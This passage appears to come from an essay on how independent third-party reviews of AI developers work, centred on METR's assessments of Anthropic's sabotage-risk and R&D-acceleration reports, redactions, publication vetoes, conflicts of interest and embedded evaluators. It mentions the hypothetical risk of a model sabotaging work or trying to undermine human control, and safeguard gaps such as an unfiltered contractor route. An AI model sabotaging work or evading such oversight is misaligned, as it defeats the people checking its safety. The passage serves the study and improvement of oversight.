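An independent reviewer may rely on some of the same weak evidence as the developer. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the model had not spent weeks in public use without a major incident. If Anthropic had counted the same weeks in its own assessment, METR's agreement added less evidence than it appeared to.

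METR saw only a report for the misalignment review, though outsiders could read everything METR wrote about it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it had the right to say whether its findings depended on anything redacted. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, especially for a company worried about the pace of AI, but readers have to take METR's reading of the evidence on trust, and METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

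A veto over publication also matters when the company doesn't use it. If a company would block every unfavourable review, a published approval is still as informative as it would be without the veto, but outsiders see nothing when the reviewer objects. They can treat a review's failure to appear as a warning if they know it was under way, but otherwise they can't distinguish a blocked review from no review at all.

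Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to count as independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He argues that the standards for accountants would probably require METR staff to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic, that METR is too thinly staffed, and that it has no authority Anthropic couldn't revoke. The February review is evidence that friendship doesn't decide METR's verdicts, though social ties could still affect which questions seem worth asking. The criticism about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish an objection but can't order Anthropic to restore a safeguard.

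*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies also seldom make structured claims that a reviewer could clearly confirm or refute. A more distant reviewer would face the same problems.

Reviewers can already answer narrower questions, such as whether a classifier runs on every route to a model, or how many of 300 harmful requests a new filter misses. Both the contractor lapse and the Fable 5 update raised such questions, and answering them requires access to the systems. A reviewer who works only from a company's written report can't discover a lapse that the company has missed.

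In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Such a team could have sent a test message through the contractor platform in May 2025 and seen that nothing blocked it. Gyges's objection still applies, because Anthropic decides whether the team stays.
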